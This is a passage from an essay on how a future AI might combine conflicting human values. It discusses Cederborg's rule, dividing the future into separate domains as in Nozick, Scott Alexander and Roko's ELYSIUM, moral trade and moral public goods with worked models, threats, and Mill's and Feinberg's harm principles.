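Cederborg's rule can also conflict with the Pareto principle, as in Sen's paradox. Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book is about Lewd, and Lewd's wish that Prude read it is about Prude. If neither approves of the other's wish, both wishes are excluded. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not, though both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd not.

They could escape if each approved on condition that the other did. All their preferences would then count, and their delegates could agree that only Prude reads. Neither has a reason to approve alone, since he would give the other man influence over his reading and get nothing in return. Cederborg's wording leaves open whether approval can be conditional. If it can't, the rule sometimes leaves everyone worse off by their own values. If it can, people can trade away their protection, as Gibbard's contract allowed.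 A fanatic could then offer Steve extra resources for approving a mild punishment. But Steve would lose nothing by refusing, so he would be in a much better position than under the lottery.

### Constitutional rights and consent

Constitutional rights usually limit what a government may do, whatever its voters want, whereas Cederborg's rule limits which wishes influence the AI. A constitution may stop the state from taking Steve's house for a new railway without compensation, even if nobody involved has thought about him. Cederborg's rule would not, because a wish for a railway is not a wish about Steve. But a hostile government can look for gaps in a constitution, and a superintelligence would be much better at finding them. Each kind of protection covers something the other misses, so a designer could reasonably want both.

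The rule also requires consent earlier than liberals normally do. They require it before one person does something to another, as when a surgeon operates on a patient. They do not require Steve's consent before voters' opinions of him can influence an election. Instead, they limit what the winners may do to him. Cederborg argues for going further because such limits might not hold against a superintelligence trying to get around them.

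A patient's consent also matters because she actually gave it and can withdraw it. Cederborg's second condition depends only on what Steve would approve of. Suppose Steve's parents want him to return to the faith he left years ago. His extrapolated volition might approve of counting their wish, while Steve himself would be appalled. Asking the actual Steve respects his decision, but he may be misinformed or under pressure from his family. A cautious designer could require both approvals, but this would exclude some wishes that Steve would, on reflection, have been glad to include.

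## The view that the future should be divided into separate domains

Under Cederborg's rule, one AI still has to choose a single climate for Maria and Steve. It would not have to choose if they lived on different planets. Some writers would therefore divide the future into domains, each a share of resources that one party governs by its own values. With enough planets, everyone could live as they liked without having to prevail over anyone else.

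Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a large-scale example. Suppose most people want a future that fits common-sense ethics, while a small group wants the greatest possible total of happiness. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then have a future close to the best it can imagine.

### Communities, islands and personal utopias

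Nozick (1974), in *A Framework for Utopia*, doubted that any one society could suit people as different as Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and Henry Ford. He proposed a framework in which people form communities by agreement. A community could ban books, restrict sex or require equal sharing, and it need not let residents opt out of its rules while they stay. A central authority would settle disputes between communities, stop them from invading each other or seizing people and property, and enforce each person's right to leave.

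Nozick lists several problems with the right to leave and does not claim to solve them. Someone may owe her community for her education, or want to leave just before it punishes her. Children need to learn that other communities exist, but their own community might not want them to hear about a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Leaving is also harder for someone who has spent most of her life in a community, so a change in its rules can trap her. He proposes that before people join, they insist on a contract that compensates them for such changes.

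Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, presents a similar idea as a story. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A common government called UniGov keeps an army to use against any colony that attacks another. Anyone who wants to leave their colony can go to a UniGov embassy and get free passage, and UniGov destroys any colony that tries to stop them. Every child must also take a UniGov class about the other colonies and how to reach them.

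Outside the story, Scott Alexander doubts that a right of exit achieves much by itself. Americans can move to a state with different policies by driving there and renting a room, but few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. An AI could make the journey free and find people houses, but it could not so easily make up for their leaving their families behind.

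*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia based on their extrapolated volition. An AI called an advocate represents each person, and people who want to live together can pool their resources. Common rules forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon, and other AIs check for aggression.

Someone who owns a whole utopia has little need to escape it, but an advocate may also create minds to live there. These minds must enthusiastically consent to being created. In the discussion of the proposal, Roko considered giving them something like UniGov's class and a chance to opt out, and perhaps testing how much of their existence was miserable.

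Nozick had already seen why consent is a weak safeguard here. In his thought experiment, people could imagine any world they liked, provided its inhabitants could leave for worlds of their own. A creator could get around this condition by imagining people who want nothing more than to be the creator's slaves. Nozick therefore prohibited describing a world in a way that, as far as its creator knew, implied that its inhabitants would most want to live there. Unless advocates faced a similar restriction, a right of exit would not protect a mind designed never to use it.

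### What crosses a border

Four things can still cause conflict between domains:

- Physical harm. An army invades, or one domain's pollution drifts into another.
- Competition for scarce or unique things. Two religions want the same hill.
- Recruitment and persuasion. A missionary broadcasts to the children next door.
- Preferences about what happens on the other side. A vegan cannot accept that anyone, anywhere, raises animals for slaughter.

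A central authority can deal with much of the physical harm. UniGov, for example, stops colonies from emitting carbon that would harm other colonies. Distance helps too. Roko points out that most human conflicts are between people who live close together, and that hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean.

Dividing the universe equally does not determine who gets a particular sacred hill. Forethought expects that some groups may care especially about our own solar system or about beautiful regions of space. A commenter on Roko's post thought everyone would prefer virtual worlds, and a hill in a virtual world can be copied without limit. A copy might be enough for a tourist but may not satisfy a pilgrim who wants the original site where a prophet stood.

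Scott Alexander handles persuasion by letting each colony decide how much contact it has with the others. UniGov's class is the exception, and it takes away an insular colony's control over the information it most wants to keep out. Nozick thought that "missionary" utopians, who want everyone to adopt their way of life willingly, would support his framework, but that "imperialistic" ones, who would use force, would not. But missionaries lose much of their reason to support the framework if every other community can block their broadcasts.

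Dividing the future into separate domains does not directly satisfy preferences about what happens in other domains. Nozick accepts this. In his view, someone made very unhappy by knowing that nonconformists exist has not been harmed, and nobody has violated his rights. That is a moral judgement about which preferences matter, much like the judgement behind filtering out some preferences.

One could try to keep the unhappy man from knowing. Roko suggested a "cosmic block", which would let you stop people in other utopias from learning anything about yours beyond the results of specified tests, such as whether torture is happening there. But, as Ng's two buttons suggested, people care about what happens to others even if they never know about it. A block might make the vegan calmer, but she objects to the slaughter itself, which would continue.

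### What an equal share is worth

Equal shares work better for parties that quickly run out of good uses for resources. Suppose a hundred parties each get 1% of everything. A gardener wants a long life, good company and some land, and extra resources soon make little difference to her. A utilitarian wants as many happy minds as possible, so twice the resources are twice as good. Let r be a party's share, as a percentage of the total. We can model the gardener's satisfaction as r/(r + 0.01) and the utilitarian's as r/100, where 1 is complete satisfaction.

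| Share of all resources | Gardener | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.9999 | 1 |

Equal shares give the gardener nearly everything she wants and the utilitarian almost nothing. If the other 99 parties are like the gardener and each gives up nine-tenths of its share, each one's utility falls from 0.99 to 0.91, while the utilitarian's rises from 0.01 to 0.90. This is why the split between the Milky Way and the other galaxies looks attractive. But the split is very unequal, and the gardeners would need a reason to agree to it.

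If all hundred parties have values like the utilitarian's but want different things, no division can do much for most of them, since whatever one gains another loses. Forethought thinks such values may become more common, because very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants takes the most to satisfy, even if that want is selfish.

Division can also waste resources that two parties could have used together. In an example from Forethought, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they share a society whose members are both blissful and wise, each may get most of what it wants from the same resources, but if they live apart, each has only half the resources. Separate owners may also underfund things they all want.

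External preferences can make even a rich gardener badly off. Suppose B's own wants are fully met by her domain, which she values at 1, but she loses k for every unit A spends on a way of life she abhors. If they split R units equally and A spends his whole half that way, her total is

1 − kR/2.

With k at 0.01, this is 0.99 when R is 2, 0 when R is 200, and −99 when R is 20,000. B has more for herself than ever, but by her own values each increase in wealth has made the future worse.

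### Cederborg's objections to ELYSIUM

In comments on Roko's post, Cederborg argued that an advocate could hurt someone in another utopia without breaking the rules. His example reuses Bob, who now wants his own utopia built by an AI that punishes heretics. Steve is a heretic, so to punish him, Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a version of what Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he gladly consents to being created. He then suffers horribly, though nobody is torturing him and the causes are inside his own mind. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would find this suffering horrific.

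Roko answered that this would be a problem only if advocates were far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg replied that he had assumed perfect enforcement and that the rules still permitted what happened to OldSteve. Roko then said that humans need not write the common rules alone, because the rules could come from an AI-assisted negotiation when ELYSIUM is set up. Cederborg pointed out that such a negotiation needs a disagreement point of its own, and that a reasonable-sounding one had already gone badly wrong in the parliamentary version of CEV.

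Roko's other answer was to extend the cosmic block until Bob's advocate did not know that Steve existed. Bob might already know Steve, so Cederborg took this to require erasing Bob's memories, including those of every conversation about Steve. Such large gaps would make it harder to extrapolate what Bob wants. His advocate would still have a duty to punish whatever heretics there were, and could look for clues in its negotiations with other advocates. Roko conceded that the advocate might create an "OldEve" instead, to mistreat someone similar to Steve. The block looks more practical for people born after the division, who would have no memories of one another to erase.

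To handle preferences about other people's utopias, Roko proposed a simulated war. If someone spends resources on a computation, anyone else can prevent it by giving up an equal amount, and the system destroys both sides' resources. Roko expected the prospect of this loss to lead the two sides to negotiate. The mechanism would also give people who hated something inside ELYSIUM an alternative to attacking the whole system.

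B's willingness to sacrifice resources to stop A's spending is a fair test of how much she cares if she has good uses for those resources. When an extra unit is worth 1 to her, she will sacrifice it to stop a unit of A's spending only if k is greater than 1. But when her own wants are met, a spare unit is worth nothing to her, so she will sacrifice it however small k is.

Cederborg gives examples of how this weakness can be exploited. With equal shares, ten people with modest needs can destroy everything that nine others own and still keep a tenth of their own resources. A 55% majority can give up 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45%, then use its remaining 10% to hurt the minority. Either group could also threaten to do this to make people live differently.

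Roko replied that a majority so determined to destroy the rest would prevent anyone from building a version of ELYSIUM that forbade it. He added that threats would have to be banned too, as most countries ban protection rackets. Cederborg answered that a majority might hurt the minority if doing so required no sacrifice, yet not care enough to fight beforehand for the chance to do it. He also said that banning threats achieves little if the people making them are happy to carry them out anyway. Cederborg's argument is stronger, because the scheme relies on losses to deter people, and those with more than they can use lose nothing they care about.

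Roko thought people were more likely to haggle over what rights they should have in one another's utopias, and admitted to having no fully satisfactory answer to that.

### Defining a border

Critch, who wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, has tried to define them without relying on property law. Critch (2023) defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space, or of an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. In an essay read on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), he describes boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of bargaining theory. They could, for example, be used to define a baseline of non-interference.

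In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch builds a formal definition on the idea of a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Critch divides the blanket into a passive part P, such as a person's eyes, and an active part A, such as her hands. If V is the inside and E the environment, the leakage inwards is

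I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the values of V and A a moment later. It measures how much the environment helps you predict what she will be and do next, when you already know V, A and P. Reading a letter adds nothing to it, because the letter reaches her through her eyes. A bullet she never saw coming adds a good deal.

This could help an AI recognize physical intrusions, but it doesn't help much with the other conflicts between domains. Even a highly manipulative letter causes no leakage. There is also no leakage between two galaxies that exchange no signals, even if the people in one hate what the people in the other do.

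There are also technical problems. Leakage depends on which events are likely, so if nobody ever shoots, a man in a tent scores as well as a man in a bunker. Movement is also a problem, because if each variable describes one small region at one moment, no fixed set of variables surrounds a grasshopper both when it jumps left and when it jumps right.

Causal separation also doesn't settle whether the boundary around a household or the boundary around a boy's body should take priority when a father beats his son at home.

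### A common law

Even a minimal common law would have to forbid invasion and theft, limit pollution and other spillovers, let people refuse unwanted contact, and guarantee that they can leave and that they know they can. It would probably also need some protection for the minds that people create inside their domains.

A majority could turn several of these rules against a minority. Scott Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. The loose principle would revive old disputes, with one side demanding a ban on gay marriage on the grounds that it will spread disease, and the other demanding a ban on religious schools on the grounds that they will produce hate crimes. But the strict principle would not let UniGov act against carbon emissions, so the law has to cover some indirect harms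 and exclude others.

Nozick ran into the same difficulty with public streets. He asked whether a majority, if it is allowed to ban nudity there because people find it offensive, may also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they have given to the poor. He left the question unresolved. Separate domains have no shared streets, but they do have a common law, and a majority may be offended that the law permits something they detest.

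Rules about creating minds could be especially hard on some people. *everything is okay* describes a utopia run by an AI called Elua, which stops some people who badly want families from starting them. Its author acknowledged this when asked, but thought many of them could accept an alternative. For example, a couple might merge copies of their minds into a new one, which would consent in advance to becoming childlike. A couple who wanted an ordinary baby still could not have one, however much of the universe they owned.

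It also matters who can amend the law. If a simple majority can, people who mildly dislike something can ban what a minority values most. If amendments must be unanimous, a single objector can block protection for kinds of mind that nobody foresaw. Nozick would permanently fix the framework's voluntary character and leave the details open to improvement, but the details include how much a community must tell its children. If delegates bargain over them, preferences about other people's domains come back into the negotiations. A religious colony might then have to give up part of its share to keep outsiders from teaching its children, while colonies that had never objected to such teaching would give up nothing.

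## The view that preferences about others are a reason to trade

A vegan who cannot stop other people from raising animals on their own share of the future can still offer them something in exchange for not doing so. Then nobody has to decide whether her wish is protective or meddlesome, or how much weight to give it. Its weight is set by how much she is willing to give up for it, and the others are free to refuse.

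### Two moral trades

In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poor, but he eats meat for convenience and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to fight it. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income instead. Paul's small sacrifice then brings the poor several hundred dollars a year, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

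The parties can also hold opposite views on the same issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress. Her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that their gifts will cancel out and suggests that they both give to Oxfam, which they both like. Each would rather give $1,000 to their own side than to Oxfam, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to two gifts that cancel out.

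This deal can still be worth making when the two disagree considerably about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other side. Rebecca then sees the two gifts together as equivalent to $500 for her own campaign. She should still accept if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for her campaign.

Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc uses a narrower definition in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, where each party must also wish that the other shared its beliefs. If a Jewish employee works at Christmas and a Christian colleague covers Saturdays, both can keep their holy days, but Pelc does not count this as moral trade because neither minds what the other does. His definition therefore covers only trades over external preferences. It also makes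 trade second-best, since Victoria would be happier if Paul came to care about animals.

### Different priorities and a starting point

Victoria and Paul can trade because each cares most about something the other gives up little to provide. Pelc imagines an extreme case in which each person cares about only one issue, different for everyone, and is indifferent to the rest. With no barriers to trade, these people could do as well by their own values as if they had all agreed on one issue. Polarization makes such trades harder to find. If people's views on guns, diet and the climate all follow their party, there are few issues that only one of two opponents cares about.

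The parties also need a status quo to improve on. Ord calls this the default, and it serves as the disagreement point. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing by trading with him.

Sometimes no option beats the default for both parties, but they can create one that does. Ord describes two people who usually spend Sunday on separate projects and would achieve more together. Suppose each rates working separately at 5, joint work on their own project at 8, and joint work on the other's at 4. Neither will agree to join the other's project outright, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 6 for each. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable giving to the other's favourite cause.

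Trade also changes the earlier example in which A and B divide one unit of resources and B loses k for every unit A spends. With a fallback of half each, B's objection had no effect, because the parties had nothing to exchange except resources. Suppose A can switch to another way of life that B doesn't mind and that A finds 90% as good. B offers A a payment t to switch. The Nash product is

(0.9t − 0.05) × (k/2 − t),

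which is largest at t = k/4 + 1/36, up to the half that B owns.

| k | B pays | A's final share | B's utility without a deal | B's utility with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.5 | 0 |

B gains from all these deals, but the more B minds what A does, the more A can demand. B's dislike reduced A's share when the fallback was nothing, but here it increases A's share, until B hands over everything it owns. Some compensation seems fair if A gives up a religion practised in private, but not if A gives up beating a child.

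### Trust between traders

Victoria can't see what Paul eats when he is alone. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust, and thinks receipts, occasional checks or money held in escrow can often solve it. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish, because Victoria also has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and Paul himself may not know. Contracts can't settle that, so Ord expects moral trade to work best over short periods and between people who trust each other's word.

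There have been a few attempts to organize moral trade among strangers. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. In 2012, a site called RePledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, as Rebecca and Christopher did, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on the matter. Pelc, however, reports that the commission eventually approved the plan and the founder ran out of money.

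Idealized delegates should find trust easier. An AI that could extrapolate Paul's volition would probably also know whether he was about to change his diet anyway. It might also find that Paul would care about animals on reflection, in which case Victoria would not need to offer him anything to change his diet.

### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good serves two value systems at once. One example is the blissful and wise society described earlier, which comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. A later Forethought paper, *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), explains how much such goods can add. In its example, two people each control a galaxy. One wants as much pleasure as possible and the other as much freedom as possible, and for both of them twice the resources are twice as good.

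Let h be the value of the hybrid good to each person, as a fraction of what their own favourite good would provide from the same resources. Without a trade, each person fills one galaxy with their favourite and gets a value of 1. If they fill both galaxies with the hybrid, each gets 2h. They gain only if h is more than a half, and since h can't exceed 1, neither can more than double their value. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred equal parties and one good that was nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought thinks such a good is unlikely to exist in most cases.

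The limit is much less severe when one party has little use for extra resources. In the example of the gardeners and the utilitarian, the utilitarian's value rose ninetyfold, while each gardener lost less than a tenth of hers.

Having similar values doesn't necessarily make two people better trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both value worship above all but worship different deities. No act of worship serves both, so each may have more to gain from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

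### Moral public goods

Larger gains are possible when people share a weak preference. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief whoever paid for it. People in his position might all be willing to contribute, but only if everyone else did.

Christiano (2020) named such goods in *Moral public goods*, using the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving the coin away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If all thousand nobles give a coin, however, he values the result at ten times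 the coin he gave up. No noble would donate alone, but all of them could favour a tax on nobles.

Forethought applies this to a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the paper's name for whatever best satisfies the values they share. Each person values consensium only a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves. If everyone acts alone, all the resources go to simulations and each person gets a value of 1. If they all fund consensium, each gets

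1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

In a more detailed model, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium.

| | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
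| One person owns everything | $400 | The rest of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The notes to Forethought's paper derive each row from the value one more dollar would add. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), where x is the number of dollars already spent on them. A dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on consensium would add only five trillionths. The values for basics and simulations are equal when x is 400, so someone acting alone spends $400 on basics and everything else on simulations. With equal shares, each person has $10,000 and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations, which produces the second row.

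Suppose they agree that whatever one person gives to consensium, everyone gives. Each dollar a person gives then brings the total given to ten billion dollars, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to their utility. That is more than a dollar spent on simulations adds, and more than a dollar spent on basics adds once spending on basics passes $100. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, and their utility rises from 260 to 505.

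With fewer than five billion people, consensium would never beat simulations in this model. Forethought takes this as a reason to distribute power widely, provided people can coordinate.

### The incentive to free-ride

In the same model, each person would do even better by keeping the whole $10,000 while everyone else contributed, which would give them a utility of about 755 instead of 505. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody funds consensium.

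Governments solve this by taxing people, although taxpayers then also pay for things they don't value. Forethought looked for voluntary alternatives and was surprised at how badly they worked. One is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one mistaken or stubborn person can block the deal. If only 90% have to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay.

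Forethought modelled a contract of the second kind with 1,000 people, each of whom values a dollar of consensium at a hundredth of a dollar spent privately. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time, even though success would give each signer a benefit worth $9 for $1. In a population of 100 million people who value consensium at a thousandth of one percent of private spending, a contract that would give each signer $900 of value for $1 succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. A signature changes the outcome only when the contract would otherwise be exactly one signature short, which almost never happens in a large population.

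Delegates who know one another's values could avoid some of this, because a deal designed to suit everyone would not fail because someone acted unpredictably. But Forethought points out that people who expected such a deal could change their values beforehand. Someone who no longer cared about consensium would have no reason to contribute, so the others might leave him out and fund it themselves, and he would have gained by his old values. The designer could promise to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might race to change their values before the promise was made. For CEV, the date from which the AI extrapolates people's values could therefore matter a good deal.

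Free-riding may also be less tempting to people who know that others reason as they do. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a game with 20 players, each of whom can take $5 or give every other player $2. If all take, each gets $5, and if all give, each gets $38. Oesterheld argues that players who think alike should give, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. The argument helps only if the players accept such evidence as a reason to give.

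### Where the result fails

People may not give more to shared causes when coordination makes giving more effective. Forethought notes that people rarely donate a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity is far more effective than they thought. Someone who always gives 5% to shared causes will still give 5% when coordination makes each dollar achieve ten billion times as much. This is perhaps the most worrying exception because it describes how people behave now, though their idealized delegates might behave differently.

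Trade is also unnecessary if everyone's values converge completely, and impossible if people have no values in common. Where values partly overlap, people may prefer a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to the nation 0.01 times as much as private goods, and consensium 0.0001 times as much. Joining a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of each dollar by 10 million, while joining ten billion people to fund consensium multiplies it by only a million.

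Dividing resources widely can even reduce spending on the shared good. Consider 100 people, each with utility √x + 0.1√g, where x is their own private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. A single owner of everything would spend about 1% on the shared good. With equal shares, the hundred would spend about 0.01% if they didn't coordinate and half of everything if they did. Now suppose each person wants just one unit of private goods and values each unit of the shared good 0.005 times as much. If the total is 1,000 units, a single owner would spend 999 on the shared good, while a hundred coordinated people would take one unit each and spend the remaining 900 on it.

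The shared good that people pay for may harm others. If a million people each valued punishing heretics a thousandth as much as their own pursuits, the same calculation would favour paying for punishment together. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as a possible result, but doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That may be right overall, but the heretics in this example would be safer if their neighbours had remained selfish. A mild wish to hurt someone ordinarily does little harm because nobody will pay to satisfy it alone, but coordination lets people satisfy it by paying together.

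### Pelc's experiments

Pelc tested whether Americans would accept deals like Rebecca and Christopher's in two survey experiments in 2024, with about 4,300 respondents. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause, while someone called Taylor planned to give $100 to the opposing one. A friend suggested that both give instead to a charity the respondent liked, chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental group. Pelc randomly assigned some people to consider donations to the Democrats or Republicans and others to consider donations to pro-choice or pro-life groups.

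Of the respondents, 86.2% accepted the party deal and 73% accepted the abortion deal. Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive in a second experiment, which took place in the last days before the presidential election, included only 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans, and offered public parks as the alternative cause. About 83% still accepted.

People with stronger views were less willing to accept the deal. In the second experiment, 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderates. Whether Pelc described the other party as moderate or strongly committed made almost no difference. He had expected a more committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, since the deal would keep money from a more determined enemy. He suggests that dislike of dealing with such a person may have cancelled this out.

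His model of the deal suggests another reason for strong partisans to hesitate. A partisan values a dollar for their own side at γ and a dollar for the park at α. If both donate $100 to their parties, the effects cancel and each gets 0. If both redirect the money to the park, each gets 200α, however strong their views. But someone who breaks the deal while the other keeps it gains a further 100(γ − α), so stronger views make cheating more tempting.

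In the second experiment, atheists were more willing to trade than believers, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them. In the first, the difference between atheists and others fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence on moral reasoning is weaker than Pelc's summary suggests. In the first experiment, he asked people how much they agreed that, for example, killing is always wrong or sacrificing one person to save many is permissible. Those who judged more by consequences were somewhat more willing to trade, but this result was significant only at the 10% level, and the second experiment found no effect.

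Pelc also asked people in the first experiment for their main reason to hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| The other person may not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| The deal would betray my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

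Distrust was the most common single concern, but on abortion the two objections to bargaining over beliefs together outnumbered it, by 29% to 23%. Some respondents first read a short account of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc had expected this to make such deals seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept one. He thinks it may have reminded them of their discomfort with trading principles, a reaction psychologists study as taboo trade-offs.

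These results show that participants were broadly open to an easy kind of deal, in which the money was imaginary, the gifts were equal, and nobody had to change how they lived. Agreeing to send $100 to a children's hospital is much less demanding than giving up meat, let alone a religious practice. Pelc's paper is also an early draft. It reports no statistically significant effect of a completed trade on attitudes to the other party. The abstract of a later conference version, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, reports evidence that trading may increase political tolerance.

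### Threats

To trade with people, you need to know what they care about, and the same knowledge would let you threaten them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. A trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives her the resources.

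Some threats may also be carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which 1% of all resources go to doing the worst thing possible by someone's values. If harm and benefit count equally, that future loses only two percentage points of its value. If the harm counts a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing, as with one hostile delegate in a hundred. Carried-out threats are therefore an especially large risk for moral views that give most weight to preventing suffering, and for views on which good things soon stop adding value and cannot make up for bad ones. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to those who make threats, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

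Moral public goods may add to the danger, because a single threat can target everyone who shares a concern. Forethought doubts that this would leave such groups worse off overall, but thinks it could be bad for people who mainly want to avoid terrible outcomes, since they would share the risk but gain less from the trade.

As a remedy, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a legal system that reliably prevents such threats. They think prevention is worth considerable effort and sacrifice, but are unsure whether all parties would accept such a system or whether it would last. Existing law forbids extortion, and courts often refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress, but some threats to destroy what others value are still legal. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect this is because the line is hard to draw objectively. They say they have not studied the problem in depth, and that little public writing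 on it exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

Ord discusses how moral trade could create perverse incentives. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. This is less reassuring when refusing to pay leaves animals to suffer.

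A baseline of non-interference protects Bob from threats against himself, but not from what Alice may do to animals on her own share. To stop her from exploiting his concern, the rules would have to treat a farmer who has always kept hens differently from one who bought them because a rich vegan lives next door. Both farmers do the same thing and ask for the same payment, and differ only in what they would have done if the vegan had not cared. This is the question of counterfactual trust again. A court could rarely tell what each farmer would have done, but an AI that knew their motives might be able to.

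## Can protective concern be told apart from meddling?

Even a trade needs a starting point, which determines whether a farmer must pay for permission to keep hens in cages or a vegan must pay him to stop. Whoever sets it has to decide whether the vegan's objection is more like objecting to child abuse or to someone's religion. Filters on preferences and common laws between domains require the same decision.

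### Mill's harm principle

In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed what is now called the harm principle, which holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. If an action would be bad only for him, or others merely think it wrong, they may argue with him but not compel him.

Almost everything a person does affects somebody else, so Mill required definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to other people before society could interfere. He would not punish a man just for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Some losses give nobody grounds to object. The winner of a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but they can object only if the winner cheated.

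Mill also refused to count people's distress at how others live. A bigot accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings might answer that they ignore his by continuing to worship as they do. Mill thought their feelings and his were no more comparable than a thief's wish to take a purse and its owner's wish to keep it. The analogy is good, but it assumes we already know which choices are each person's own to make.

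Mill also worried about where the opposite view would lead. A temperance campaigner of the time claimed that the drink trade violated his "social rights" by creating disorder around him. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should, as judged by whoever claimed the right.

Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, asks whether moral distress could count as harm under Mill's principle. He thinks analysing the word "harm" can't settle this, so he looks at Mill's reasons for the principle. Mill believed that societies improve when something shakes people's moral complacency, and Waldron concludes that Mill must have regarded moral distress as good. That is a reason to ignore it in a living society, but it carries less weight among idealized delegates, who have already considered the arguments that a shock might have led their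 clients to notice.

A delegate may also object to something its client would never find out about and so would never be distressed by. To apply Mill's rule to a bargain, a designer would have to set aside the objector's frustrated wish as well as any unhappiness it causes.

### Offence, consent and sovereignty

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg allowed more grounds for coercion than Mill did. *Harm Principles* quotes his view that preventing harm to others is "always an appropriate reason" for coercion. On this version, preventing harm is not enough by itself to justify a law, and other reasons can help to justify one. Feinberg also accepted an offence principle, which covers some conduct that upsets people without harming them.

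The offence principle gives distress some weight, but Feinberg limited it. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he points out that sexual conduct usually offends others because it takes place in public. Laws against public lewdness can prevent that offence and leave consenting adults alone at home. This solution helps less when delegates know everything the AI knows, because no conduct is then hidden from them. It also helps less with what Feinberg called profound offence. People may mind the mistreatment of dead bodies, for example, whether or not they see it.

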